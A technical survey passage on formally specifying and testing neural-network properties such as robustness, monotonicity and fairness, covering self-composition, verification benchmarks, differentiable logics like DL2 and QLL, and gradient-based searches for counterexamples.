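Monotonicity can be specified with only linear inequalities, in a language that can refer to two inputs. The specification must require the two inputs to be equal in every feature except the one being tested, which is easy to forget. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) give a version for an output that must never rise as feature i rises, but it constrains only feature i. Any two inputs with the same value of i would then need the same output, since each value is at least as high as the other. The output could depend only on feature i, which is presumably not what anyone wants from a network with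 many features.

Global robustness also compares two inputs, and the obvious way to write it fails. If all pairs of inputs within ε of each other had to get the same class, a tester could go from a picture of a 3 to a picture of an 8 in steps smaller than ε, and the class could never change on the way. Only a network that gives every input the same class would pass. Boetius and Leue formalise two alternatives from earlier work. One limits how far the scores may move:

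$$\forall x, x':\ \|x-x'\|_\infty \le \delta \ \rightarrow\ \|N(x)-N(x')\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The other version gives the classifier an extra class that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs must get the same class unless at least one gets the extra class. This version tolerates instability on meaningless noise, but a network that always returns the extra class would satisfy it, so a tester has to check accuracy as well. Both versions need linear inequalities over two inputs, and the second also needs "or".

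A Lipschitz bound lets the permitted change grow with the distance between the inputs:

$$\forall x, x':\ \|N(x)-N(x')\|_\infty \le K\,\|x-x'\|_\infty$$

For the toy network max(0, 2x + 1), the smallest K that works is 2. A network that satisfies the bound also satisfies the first version of global robustness with ε = Kδ. Linear inequalities and "or" can express the formula, so it doesn't need a language with norms. The bound is violated when some output rises or falls by more than K times the change in every input. DroNet has two outputs and 40,000 inputs, so this gives four cases of 80,000 inequalities each.

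Equivalence compares two networks on one input, as the query about the retrained DroNet does:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \|N(x)-N'(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The formula for an equivalence property needs linear inequalities and a way to refer to two networks, which may have quite different designs. Shriver and colleagues wrote 291 equivalence properties, 91 of them global, for a pair of image classifiers, one with 62,464 neurons and the other with more than 588,000.

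### Fairness with a learned distance

Individual fairness means that a network treats similar people similarly. As a formula it resembles robustness, with a distance d between people in place of the distance between pictures:

$$d(x,x') \le \epsilon \ \rightarrow\ \operatorname{argmax} N(x) = \operatorname{argmax} N(x')$$

The difficulty is choosing d. Dependency fairness, a very simple version, counts two people as similar if they differ only in one sensitive attribute, such as sex. The tester runs the network once for each of the attribute's A possible values and requires the same class every time, so dependency fairness is an A-safety property. Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network. Other inputs, such as a postcode, may still reveal the attribute.

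Nagisetty and colleagues instead use a distance that earlier researchers learned from data. Logistic regression models first learn to predict the protected attributes from a person's other features. The directions in the input space that these models rely on form a sensitive subspace, and the distance ignores movement along it:

$$d^2(x,x') = (x-x')^{\top} P\,(x-x')$$

where P is a matrix that removes the sensitive directions. Two applicants who differ only along those directions are at distance zero, however different their records look, and the network has to give them the same class. If the regression models miss a proxy for the protected attribute, the distance treats it as a legitimate difference between people.

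The formula multiplies variables together, so the linear fragment cannot express it, and a tester needs a language with quadratic or general differentiable terms. If the rule applied to every possible pair, it would also have the same problem as naive global robustness, because a chain of small steps connects any two applicants. A practical test therefore fixes x as a particular person and searches for a similar person whom the network treats differently.

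### Making one network out of several copies

Most verifiers accept a rule about one run of one network, so testing the loan rule takes some construction. Suppose the bank's network computes a score s that is positive for "accept" and negative for "refuse". A tester can build a larger network from three parts:

1. The first part takes an applicant's details and a second income. It produces two applicants, x with the higher income and x′ with the lower, who are otherwise identical.
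2. The second part consists of two copies of the bank's network with the same weights, which compute s(x) and s(x′).
3. The last part returns the larger of s(x) and −s(x′).

The large network's output is negative exactly when the bank's network refuses the richer applicant and accepts the poorer one. For example, a score of −0.2 for the richer applicant and 0.1 for the poorer one gives max(−0.2, −0.1) = −0.1, which is a violation. The requirement "falling income never turns a refusal into an acceptance" has therefore become "the large network's output is never below zero", which is a reachability property over a box.

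This technique is called self-composition. Boetius and Leue prove the general version, in which the larger network satisfies the new property if and only if the original network satisfies the old one. The tester sets the weights of the added parts by hand instead of training them, using identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so that these parts compute the conditions exactly. A maximum expresses "or" and a minimum expresses "and". Together they cover all the comparisons above except the quadratic fairness distance.

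Self-composition lets tools built for local specifications handle global ones. A local robustness test uses a fixed reference image whose class is known, whereas a global test lets both inputs vary, so it has to compute both outputs. For images, global rules mostly cover meaningless noise. Global rules are more informative for networks with only a few inputs, such as an aircraft's position and speed, where most combinations can occur.

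Using two copies of the network doubles the number of neurons, and the verifier has to handle parallel paths that split and rejoin. Four of the verifiers that Shriver and colleagues considered in 2021 did not support such paths, and a fifth, built for comparing networks, accepted only fully connected layers. Boetius and Leue suggest α,β-CROWN, which accepts general graphs of operations, but they report no experiments. They note that researchers in 2017 found global robustness infeasible to verify and that later teams succeeded with specialised methods. Roy and colleagues added an "equal-to" declaration to VNN-LIB 2.0 that lets the user leave merging the copies to the solver.

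### Disguised, flow and named-entity constraints

Nagisetty and colleagues argue that a certificate of robustness within an ℓp ball is of little use, because an attacker can change the input in other ways. They wrote three less common constraints for CGDTest.

In a disguised example, the true class y comes second. Their illustrations are a handwritten 1 that a network reads as a 7, and a wanted person who passes an airport camera in disguise. The formula in their appendix compares the predicted label with other labels, which would make 7 "greater than" 3 merely because of how somebody numbered the classes. If s_j is the network's score for class j on the new input, the intended condition is

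$$\bigvee_{j \ne y}\Big( s_j > s_y \ \wedge \bigwedge_{k \ne y,\,j} s_y > s_k \Big)$$

Class y ranks second when some class j scores higher than y and y scores higher than all the others. With ten classes, this gives nine cases, one for each choice of j, and each case consists of nine comparisons that the linear fragment can easily express.

The constraint does not limit how far the new input can be from the original picture. Nagisetty and colleagues reason that the new input is still similar in some sense, since the network has fairly high confidence in y. But a class can rank second with a probability of only 0.3% if there are ten classes and the winner has 98%. The argument also uses the output of the network under test as the measure of similarity.

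An input that meets the constraint may therefore be noise, or a good 7 for which ranking 7 first and 1 second is correct. A good classifier should break the corresponding rule, "no valid picture puts y in second place". Finding such an input shows that the tool can steer the network's ranking. To show a mistake, somebody has to look at the picture, or the tester has to add a limit such as ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε. With that limit, the constraint describes a stricter kind of ordinary adversarial example.

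The flow constraint does include a limit, but on distortion:

$$L_{\text{flow}}(x,x') \le \delta \ \wedge\ \operatorname{argmax} M(x) \ne \operatorname{argmax} M(x')$$

Here an attacker moves pixels around instead of changing their brightness, and L_flow measures how unevenly neighbouring pixels move. Shifting a whole digit sideways by one pixel gives an L_flow of zero but nearly the largest possible ℓ∞ distance, because pixels at the edge of a stroke turn from black to white. L_flow is a smooth function with no linear equivalent, so the constraint must be stated in the differentiable fragment.

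For text, the constraint allows changes only in named entities, such as the names of people and places. A program first marks the named entities, and an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers of fixed length. If R is the set of positions that do not belong to a named entity, the constraint is

$$\bigwedge_{r \in R} x_r = x'_r \ \wedge\ \operatorname{argmax} M(x) \ne \operatorname{argmax} M(x')$$

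On the input side, this property needs only the weakest fragment of all, a box in which many sides have zero width. The difficult steps are finding the names and turning numbers back into text, which a recogniser and a decoder do outside the logic. Decoding sometimes alters other words, and Nagisetty and colleagues discard those results. Their experiment used a classifier of offensive tweets, where it matters that swapping a name preserves the meaning. It usually does, but whether a remark is offensive can depend on whom it is about.

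### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers have tested a much narrower range of properties than these languages allow. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues catalogued 17 existing benchmarks, to find out whether formulas made of linear inequalities were expressive enough for DNNF, their tool for running adversarial attacks on general properties. Their counts add up to 6,631 properties:

| Kind of property | Number |
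|---|---|
| Local robustness over a box | 6,092 |
| Local equivalence over a box | 314 |
| Local reachability over another shape | 150 |
| Local reachability over a box | 62 |
| Local robustness over another shape | 7 |
| Global reachability over a box | 4 |
| Behaviour over time | 2 |

Local robustness over a box makes up 92% of the total. The ten ACAS Xu properties appear in two benchmarks, but this barely affects the share. Only four properties are global, and none concerns monotonicity, Lipschitz bounds or fairness.

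The method behind DNNF fully covers 16 of the 17 benchmarks, all except the one about behaviour over time. The released program accepted only boxes as input regions, so it covered 13 in full and two in part. Shriver and colleagues also report that the method can express seven of eight property types. The table above omits one of the eight, global equivalence, which they found in no existing benchmark and added themselves.

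These figures are weaker evidence of expressiveness than they look, because most of the benchmarks came from the developers of verifiers, who naturally wrote properties that their own tools could read. A language that covers nearly all of these properties may still be unable to express a rule that a bank or an aircraft maker needs, such as fairness with a quadratic distance. Shriver and colleagues themselves conclude that the existing properties have limited diversity.

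The verification competition has since broadened the range. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of 25 benchmarks. Many still concern small changes to pictures, but others include:

- monotonicity, for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts or the number of results a database query will return;
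- object detection, where at least one predicted box must still identify the object after a small change to the picture;
- agreement with a simpler model, where the output must stay within a margin of a linear function of the input;
- power grids, where the predicted settings must come close to satisfying the physical laws of the network of cables.

For two of these, the format was too limited, so the proposers changed the network instead. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no suitable way to relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers of the linear-model benchmark added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. The power-grid rules use sines and cosines, which the format lacks, so the proposers built those calculations into extra layers. Such changes can make a specification language appear more expressive than it is, because part of the specification is in the network file.

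According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the competition's main track in 2026 had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and some in the second track had only that version. The tools handled most of the new files and used the old ones when they didn't support a construct. The organisers aim to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027.

### Time, probability and image content

A controller makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the inputs to the next. The benchmark that DNNF's method could not express is about a car's adaptive cruise control, which has to behave safely over a period of time. Shriver and colleagues suggest unrolling, which chains together one copy of the network per time step, with a model of the car between copies. This works for a fixed number of steps, and the tool has to be able to process the model of the car.

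Two of the 2025 benchmarks avoid long chains by using a certificate. One uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If the function falls in one step from every state in a region, stability follows without simulating the drone's whole flight. In the other benchmark, a network defines a safe set of states, and the tool has to show that no single step leads out of it. Both replace a statement about all future time with a rule about one step, but somebody has to find the certificate first. The Lyapunov benchmark also uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to that network and not necessarily to the drone.

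Properties about probabilities do not fit the usual form. A single picture cannot disprove "DroNet turns sharply on at most one picture in a million", because the property allows one bad picture. To state it, the user also has to specify how likely each picture is, and VNN-LIB 2.0 has no construct for that. A rule that a bank should accept men and women at equal rates has the same problems.

Christakis and colleagues approximate such a rule by counting. In one example, a network lands a simulated spacecraft whose engines fire with some randomness on the moon. Lowering the ground gives the network more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. Their test plays ten games at each of two ground heights, using the same ten random seeds for both, and compares the number of wins. They call this a 20-safety property, although each of the 20 games involves many calls to the network.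 The result applies only to those ten seeds and does not establish the underlying probabilities.

Rules about what a picture shows are the hardest to write in terms of pixels. One example is "If a stop sign is visible, the car brakes." Nobody can write an inequality over 40,000 brightness values that selects the pictures that contain a stop sign, so a formula can state this rule only if another learned component recognises the sign or generates the pictures.

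## Turning a constraint into a loss and searching with gradients

A formula is either true or false of an input, so evaluating it does not show how close the input is to satisfying it. If DroNet steers 4.9 degrees on a picture, the condition "more than 5 degrees" is just as false as if it steers straight. DL2 and CGDTest therefore convert the formula into a constraint loss, a number that is zero when the input satisfies the formula and positive when it does not. Researchers call a set of rules for this conversion a differentiable logic. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each input number to reduce it.

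### DL2's translation rules

Fischer and colleagues define the loss L of a formula piece by piece. For terms t and t′ and formulas A and B, the rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(t \le t') &= \max(t - t',\, 0)\\
L(t \ne t') &= \xi\cdot[\,t = t'\,]\\
L(A \wedge B) &= L(A) + L(B)\\
L(A \vee B) &= L(A)\cdot L(B)
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss of t ≤ t′ is the amount by which t exceeds t′. The square brackets stand for 1 if the two terms are equal and 0 otherwise, and ξ is a positive constant, which Fischer and colleagues set to 1 after finding that its value made little difference. The remaining comparisons follow from these. "t = t′" means t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t, so its loss is |t − t′|, and "t < t′" means t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′. Negation needs no rule, because the tool first moves each "not" inwards until it disappears.

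Fischer and colleagues' main theorem is that L(φ) = 0 if and only if the input satisfies φ. The theorem holds for each comparison by definition. Because no loss is negative, a sum is zero only when both parts are zero. A product is zero only when at least one part is zero. A search that reaches zero has therefore found an input that satisfies the user's constraint, and the tool can stop.

### One step of the search

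Suppose a formula concerns three numbers: (a ≤ 0.2) and (b ≥ 0.7 or c ≥ 0.5). DL2's rules give

$$L = \max(a-0.2,\,0) + \max(0.7-b,\,0)\cdot\max(0.5-c,\,0)$$

At a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4, the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. The gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(0.5-c) = -0.1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -(0.7-b) = -0.3$$

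Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size from the current values. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are a = 0.4, b = 0.41 and c = 0.43, and the loss falls to 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.07, or about 0.220.

The step moved c three times as far as b, although b was further from its target. In a product, the slope with respect to each factor equals the other factor, so the search moves fastest on the condition nearest to being true. That is usually sensible, since only one part of an "or" has to be true. After four steps, c is about 0.515, a is no more than 0.2, and the loss is exactly zero, even though b has reached only 0.42.

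In a real search, a, b and c would be a network's outputs, and the search would change pixels. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is the sum, over the outputs, of the slope of the loss with respect to that output times the slope of that output with respect to the pixel.

### What a step costs

Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the program runs the network on the current input and evaluates the loss. In the backward pass, it goes through the same operations in reverse, from the loss back to the input, multiplying slopes together to get the slope for every input number at once. For DroNet, one backward pass gives all 40,000 slopes and takes a comparable amount of computation to running the network once more. Nudging the pixels one at a time would take 40,000 extra runs. If the formula refers to two networks, or to one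 network on two inputs, each needs its own pair of passes.

The formula adds very little computation, one addition or multiplication per connective. For example, the CIFAR-100 constraint on 20 groups of classes, which has 2²⁰ cases in disjunctive normal form, becomes a sum of 20 products. Gradient search can therefore handle a rich constraint language on large networks. However, the number of steps it may need has no limit, and the loss is not guaranteed to reach zero.

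### Łukasiewicz's rules and their flat regions

Nagisetty and colleagues say that CGDTest translates "and" and "or" with the rules of Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic that assigns each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). But the rules they print are DL2's sum and product.

The two sets of rules differ most for "or". In Łukasiewicz logic, "A or B" has a truth value of min(1, x + y), where x and y are the truth values of A and B. If d₁ = 1 − x and d₂ = 1 − y are the distances from full truth, the distance for "A or B" is

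$$\max(0,\ d_1 + d_2 - 1)$$

Łukasiewicz's rule gives zero for distances of 0.3 and 0.1, as for b and c above. The formula would count as satisfied although neither of its parts is true, and a search that stops at zero would return a wrong answer. DL2's product gives 0.03, so the search continues. Nagisetty and colleagues also state that their loss is zero only when the input meets every constraint. The rules they print have this property, unlike Łukasiewicz's, so their program probably uses the printed rules.

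*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly swaps two of DL2's rules, listing "and" as a product and "or" as a sum. Under those rules, "A and B" would have zero loss whenever either part held.

Łukasiewicz's "and" has a different drawback, which Fischer and colleagues illustrate with probabilistic soft logic, an older system that uses the same rules. Suppose a formula requires two numbers between 0 and 1, x₀ and x₁, to both equal 1. Probabilistic soft logic assigns it the value max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At x₀ = x₁ = 0.2, the sum minus 1 is −0.6, so the value is 0 and stays 0 after any small change. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the search cannot progress. The same happens wherever x₀ + x₁ is below 1, which is half of all starting points. DL2's loss for the formula is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, whose gradient at (0.2, 0.2) is (−1,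 −1), so a descent step raises both numbers.

### The CGD algorithm

CGDTest's search algorithm is called Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD). Given a network M, a class y, a step size α and a constraint φ, it looks for an input x that satisfies φ and that M assigns to class y.

1. Translate φ into a constraint loss.
2. Fill x with random numbers.
3. Run the network. If it predicts class y and the constraint loss is zero, return x.
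4. Compute two numbers: the constraint loss, and a classification loss that measures how far the network is from predicting y.
5. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to x, add the two gradients, and subtract α times the total from x.
6. Go back to step 3.

As written, this loop never ends if no solution exists, so the tool has a time limit. Nagisetty and colleagues also describe several additions missing from their listing. The program adds a small, unspecified amount of noise to help the search escape dead ends. It searches from a batch of starting points that already meet the input constraints, instead of from a single point. Users who accept an input that mostly satisfies the constraint can set the search to stop once the constraint loss is below a small number δ.

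To find an adversarial example with this loop, the user has to set y to a wrong class. Elsewhere in the paper, y is the correct class, which the network must not assign to the new input. If y meant that here, the program would have to raise the classification loss instead of lowering it.

### Penalties and projections

After each step, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack algorithm, moves the input to the nearest point of the allowed region. For a box, this means clipping each number to its range. CGD instead turns the limits on the input into penalties, which pull the input back gradually while the classification loss pulls it elsewhere.

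The toy network max(0, 2x + 1) shows the difference. Suppose the search is for an input x ≤ 0.7 with an output of at least 2.5. There is none, because the output at 0.7 is 2.4. PGD climbs to 0.7 and stays there. The penalty version minimises

$$\max(x-0.7,\,0) + \max(2.5-(2x+1),\,0)$$

Between 0.7 and 0.75, raising x adds to the first term at a rate of 1 but reduces the second at a rate of 2, so the search goes past the limit and settles at 0.75, with a loss of 0.05. The loss is above zero, so the tool correctly finds no solution. With a tolerance δ of 0.1, it would return 0.75, an input that breaks the precondition.

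Projection requires a region where the nearest allowed point is quick to find. Fischer and colleagues list line segments and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls as examples. When DL2 searches for violations during training, it projects onto sets like these and puts only the rest of the formula into the loss. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues extended PGD from ℓ∞ balls to boxes with separate bounds for each input. They tested this on the controller of a gliding drone, where each input is a physical quantity with its own range. Penalties work for more kinds of constraints than projection does. CGDTest can use the flow constraint, which limits how unevenly neighbouring pixels move, because it needs only the gradient of that unevenness, not a projection onto the images that meet the limit.

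### Terms without a gradient

CGDTest's loss for an ordinary adversarial example x′, close to a given picture x, is

$$\max(\|x-x'\|_\infty-\delta,\ 0) + \eta\cdot[\operatorname{argmax} M(x) = \operatorname{argmax} M(x')]$$

where δ is the radius of the ball and η is 0.5. The bracket is an indicator: it is 1 while the two pictures get the same class and drops to 0 when the class changes. Everywhere else it is constant, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of this loss can pull x′ back into the ball, but it can't show which pixels to change to reach another class. Only the classification loss in step 4 provides that direction, which is why CGD needs a second loss. Nagisetty and colleagues' losses for flow, fairness and text contain the same indicator.

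DL2 avoids the problem by rewriting statements about classes as comparisons between scores, each of which has a gradient. It compares logits instead of probabilities to prevent numerical trouble.

With ten classes, the statement "x gets any class except 3" is harder for DL2, because it is an "or" of nine comparisons and its loss is a product of nine gaps. The product is a billion if each gap is 10 and a billionth if each is 0.1. The test queries Fischer and colleagues published avoid such products by naming the class the input should get.

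### Terms on different scales

A sum treats its terms as if they were in the same units. Consider the search for a violation of the DroNet rule, where p is the collision probability and θ is the steering angle in degrees. Leaving out the constraint on pixels and the terms for strict inequality, the loss is

$$\max(p-0.1,\,0) + \max(\theta+5,\,0)\cdot\max(5-\theta,\,0)$$

The first term, which depends on the collision probability, is at most 0.9. Between −5 and 5 degrees, the second term equals 25 − θ², so it can be as high as 25 and initially outweighs the first. If the same angle is in radians, the second term is at most 0.0076 and the first dominates. Changing the unit therefore changes how the search behaves, even though the rule is the same.

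Fischer and colleagues found that when a constraint combined an ℓ∞ distance with a logit, gradient methods tended to reduce one term greedily and neglect the other. Their main remedy is to take constraints out of the loss. In one query for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, DL2 passes the 6,144 bounds on pixel values to its optimiser, L-BFGS-B, which accepts a lower and an upper bound for each variable. This leaves 11 terms in the loss: nine comparisons between class scores and two limits on the distance from a given picture.

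DL2 also splits a limit on the ℓ∞ norm into one limit for each coordinate. Suppose three pixels exceed the permitted change by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient corrects only one pixel at a time. With separate limits, the loss is the sum, 0.6, and all three pixels move back at once.

Another remedy is to measure violations relative to the size of the numbers. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) point out that DL2 treats 21,000 ≤ 20,000 as a violation a thousand times worse than 21 ≤ 20. They use

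$$\frac{\max(x-y,\,0)}{|x|+|y|}$$

as the distance from truth of x ≤ y, which gives about 0.024 in both cases. This formula works badly for thresholds of zero. If y is 0, every positive x gives exactly 1, so the slope disappears.

### Local minima

A search can also stop at a point where every small change makes the loss worse, even though a solution exists elsewhere. For example, a network's output might peak at 2 near one input and at 3 near another. A search for an output of at least 2.5 that starts near the lower peak climbs to 2 and stays there, with a loss of 0.5.

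Gradient search can get stuck on the DroNet loss for a different reason. The slope of 25 − θ² is −2θ, which is zero when the network steers exactly straight. A random start is usually enough to avoid this, because any small deviation from straight makes the slope nonzero. When Fischer and colleagues tested the same shape separately by searching for a single number below −c or above c, every run succeeded.

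For harder cases, tools search from several starting points. CGDTest adds noise and uses a batch of starting points, and DL2 restarts its optimiser from newly sampled values if it finds no solution within a set time. Flinkow and colleagues note that PGD often fails when the number or size of steps is badly chosen. For their 2024 comparison, they used Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size during the search, with between 3 and 70 random restarts.

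### Searching through text

Gradient search makes small changes to numbers, which it can't do to words because no word lies partway between "Paris" and "London". For their named-entity constraint, Nagisetty and colleagues therefore search over the encoder's vectors. They pad every text to the same length so they know which positions in a vector belong to which words. CGD changes only the values at the positions of named entities, and a decoder turns the result back into text.

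If R is the set of positions outside the named entities, the loss is

$$\sum_{r\in R}\big(\max(x_r-x'_r,\,0)+\max(x'_r-x_r,\,0)\big) + \eta\cdot[\operatorname{argmax} M(x) = \operatorname{argmax} M(x')]$$

DL2 translates "x and x′ are equal at every position in R" into a loss that simplifies to the sum of |x_r − x′_r| over the positions r in R. Gradient descent has trouble reaching exact equality. For example, a search for the number 1 that starts at 0.2 and moves in fixed steps of 0.3 goes to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, then alternates between 0.8 and 1.1 without reaching 1. Holding the positions in R fixed avoids this problem because their part of the loss is then always zero.

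Besides discarding the texts in which decoding altered other words, a tester should encode each remaining text again and run the classifier on it, because the list of numbers that fooled the network may not correspond exactly to any text. The classifier in Nagisetty and colleagues' experiment took the encoded numbers as its input and had about 100,000 parameters, so each gradient had to pass through only a small network, although the full language model behind it has over 110 million parameters.

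### DL2's query experiment

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 on 18 query templates. The simplest only runs a network. Others search for an input of a given class, an adversarial example, or a picture that two networks classify differently. They filled in each template ten times for each of five image datasets, with a two-minute limit per query. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits (MNIST) to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. They skipped ImageNet for the two templates that needed a network that generates or evaluates pictures.

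DL2 solved 835 of the 880 queries, usually within 40 seconds. In two of the templates, DL2 starts from a given picture and searches for one that gets a different, specified class. One of these templates also limits the ℓ∞ distance from the original.

| Dataset | All queries solved | New class, no distance limit | New class within a distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 178 of 180 | 10 of 10, in 0.2 s | 10 of 10, in 6.4 s |
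| Fashion-MNIST | 178 of 180 | 10 of 10, in 0.2 s | 10 of 10, in 1.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 of 180 | 10 of 10, in 0.3 s | 10 of 10, in 6.6 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 168 of 180 | 10 of 10, in 0.5 s | 9 of 10, in 32.2 s |
| ImageNet | 131 of 160 | 10 of 10, in 8.3 s | 1 of 10, in 12.0 s |

The times are averages over the successful runs. Three templates contain an ℓ∞ limit, and they account for 33 of the 45 failures, including 28 of the 29 on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues caution that some of the unsolved queries may have no solution. Another likely cause is the number of terms in the loss, because DL2 adds a separate limit for each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so DL2 could have passed these limits to the optimiser as bounds, as it does with pixel ranges. The network's size was probably not the obstacle, since the same ImageNet classifiers caused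 almost no failures in the other templates.

Another experiment increased the number of constraints. The task was to find a change to a picture of a nine that would make the network assign it a specified other class. The values of the change had to increase from left to right along each row. Applying this to all 28 rows adds 756 comparisons, and DL2 solved all nine versions in an average of 101 seconds. When the values also had to increase down every column, for a total of 1,512 comparisons, it solved only one of the nine within five minutes. Evaluating 1,512 terms takes almost no time, so the difficulty is in finding a point that satisfies all of them together.

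### What later comparisons found

Most research on differentiable logics since DL2 has been about training. To train a network to obey a rule, a program searches near the training data for inputs that break the rule, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. Several groups have compared logics for this purpose, and some also ran a verifier on the trained networks, which shows how many violations the gradient search missed.

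Flinkow and colleagues found in 2024 that training with a logic usually improved on ordinary training, but no logic was best in every case. For a rule about groups of traffic signs, the attack found no violation on 63.6% of test pictures after ordinary training, 88.6% after training with DL2 and 94.2% after training with Łukasiewicz logic. For a rule of the form "if the score for cat is at least 0.1, dog must score at least as high as frog", the figure was 37.0% after ordinary training and 97.1% with Łukasiewicz logic, while four of the eight logics did worse than ordinary training. However, the network trained with Łukasiewicz logic classified only 18.7% of pictures correctly. It had learned to keep the score for cat low even on pictures of cats, which makes the "if" part false and the rule true.

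Part of the reason that no logic wins is mathematical. A theorem from 2020 shows that no rule for "and" can have three desirable properties at once:

- "A and A" has the same value as A.
- Grouping does not matter, so "(A and B) and C" equals "A and (B and C)".
- When the parts are equally far from true, improving any one of them improves the whole.

DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and", so writing a condition twice doubles its weight in the search. If a logic takes the larger loss instead, only the worse condition affects the result. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared seven logics using the Rocq theorem prover and found that none has every property they wanted. DL2's values agree with ordinary truth, as its theorem states, but Łukasiewicz's do not.

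*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of missed violations. It introduces a new logic, QLL. The researchers trained small image classifiers with several logics, attacked them with Auto-PGD, and then ran the verifier Marabou for up to 30 seconds per image on a sample of the test set. The robustness rule requires the correct class to keep the highest score within an ℓ∞ ball. The clothing rule only forbids confusing clothes with shoes. The last column shows the cases that remain after subtracting those proved or undecided.

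| Rule and dataset | Logic used | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Undecided | Verifier found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| Robustness, MNIST | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Robustness, MNIST | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
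| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

The attack missed nearly every violation under Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller truth value. The figures are averages over five training runs and vary considerably between runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Flinkow and colleagues attribute part of the gap to gradients that vanish once a rule holds. Suppose the rule is "the score is at least 3" and the current score is 5. DL2's loss for the rule is max(3 − 5, 0) = 0, and it stays 0 after any small change to the score. The gradient is therefore zero and can't guide an attack towards a violation, even a nearby one. QLL allows negative values, so its loss is 3 − 5 = −2 and still changes with the score.

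A falsifier can avoid this problem without changing its logic by minimising the loss of the negated rule, as Fischer and colleagues do. The negated rule here is "the score is below 3", and its DL2 loss at the same point is max(5 − 3, 0) = 2, which falls as the score falls. The attacks in the table raised the loss of the rule itself, so their results probably understate what a search with DL2's rules can find.

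QLL also replaces the product for "or". If u and v are the losses of the two parts, the new loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\big(e^{-pu}+e^{-pv}\big)$$

where p is a positive number that the user sets. As p grows, this approaches the smaller of u and v. For losses of 0.3 and 0.1 and p = 5, the slopes are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the nearer condition again gets most of the push. The slopes always add up to 1, whereas those of DL2's product shrink as both conditions get close to being true.

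The drawback is that zero no longer marks the exact boundary between true and false. If both losses are 0.1 and p = 5, the formula above gives about −0.04, which would count as true even though both parts are false. Zero becomes the exact boundary only as p goes to infinity. A falsifier that uses QLL therefore has to check each candidate against the original constraint instead of relying on the loss.

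Some of the researchers behind QLL criticize DL2's theorem in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a guarantee about a loss of exactly zero is of little use, because the loss never reaches zero in practice, and that it doesn't explain why a lower loss should mean a better network. The objection is strong for training, where the loss is an average over many inputs, but weaker for finding a single counterexample. If the constraint is an inequality, a search step can cross the boundary and land well inside the permitted region, where the loss is exactly zero, as c did in the example above when it passed 0.5.

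Even a successful gradient search may not find the worst violation. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compares gradient search with the solver Z3 on ten small networks that imitate simulations of physical systems, testing whether the total mass can increase when it must not. Z3 found a violation in all ten networks, in under two seconds each, and on seven of them it found the most severe violation of any method. Gradient search took between one and four seconds. It came closest to Z3 on the two-layer networks. On the one-layer networks, Z3 could use the linear structure to search the whole region at once.

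## Rewriting a property so that standard adversarial attacks can test it

DL2 and CGDTest turn a formula into a loss and search with their own code. Free libraries such as foolbox and cleverhans already contain many adversarial attacks, but a standard attack only searches for an input that gets a different class, so it can't test a rule about steering angles. DNNF, a tool by Shriver and colleagues, lets unmodified attacks test such rules by adding layers before and after the network to make a classifier with two classes, "no violation" and "violation". An input that an attack pushes into the "violation" class corresponds to a counterexample to the original rule.

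### Building the classifier

The user writes the rule in DNNP, and DNNF converts it in five steps:

1. Negate the rule and put it in disjunctive normal form. Each part of the resulting "or" is called a disjunct and describes one way to break the rule.
2. Make a separate problem for each disjunct, and write all its comparisons as linear inequalities with ≤.
3. Put a prefix layer in front of the network. It converts numbers between 0 and 1 into inputs within the disjunct's bounds.
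4. Carry the inputs past the network and join them to its outputs, so that the last layers can use both.
5. Add a two-layer suffix that measures how far the disjunct is from being true.

If input i must lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, the prefix computes

$$x_i = l_i + (u_i - l_i)\,z_i$$

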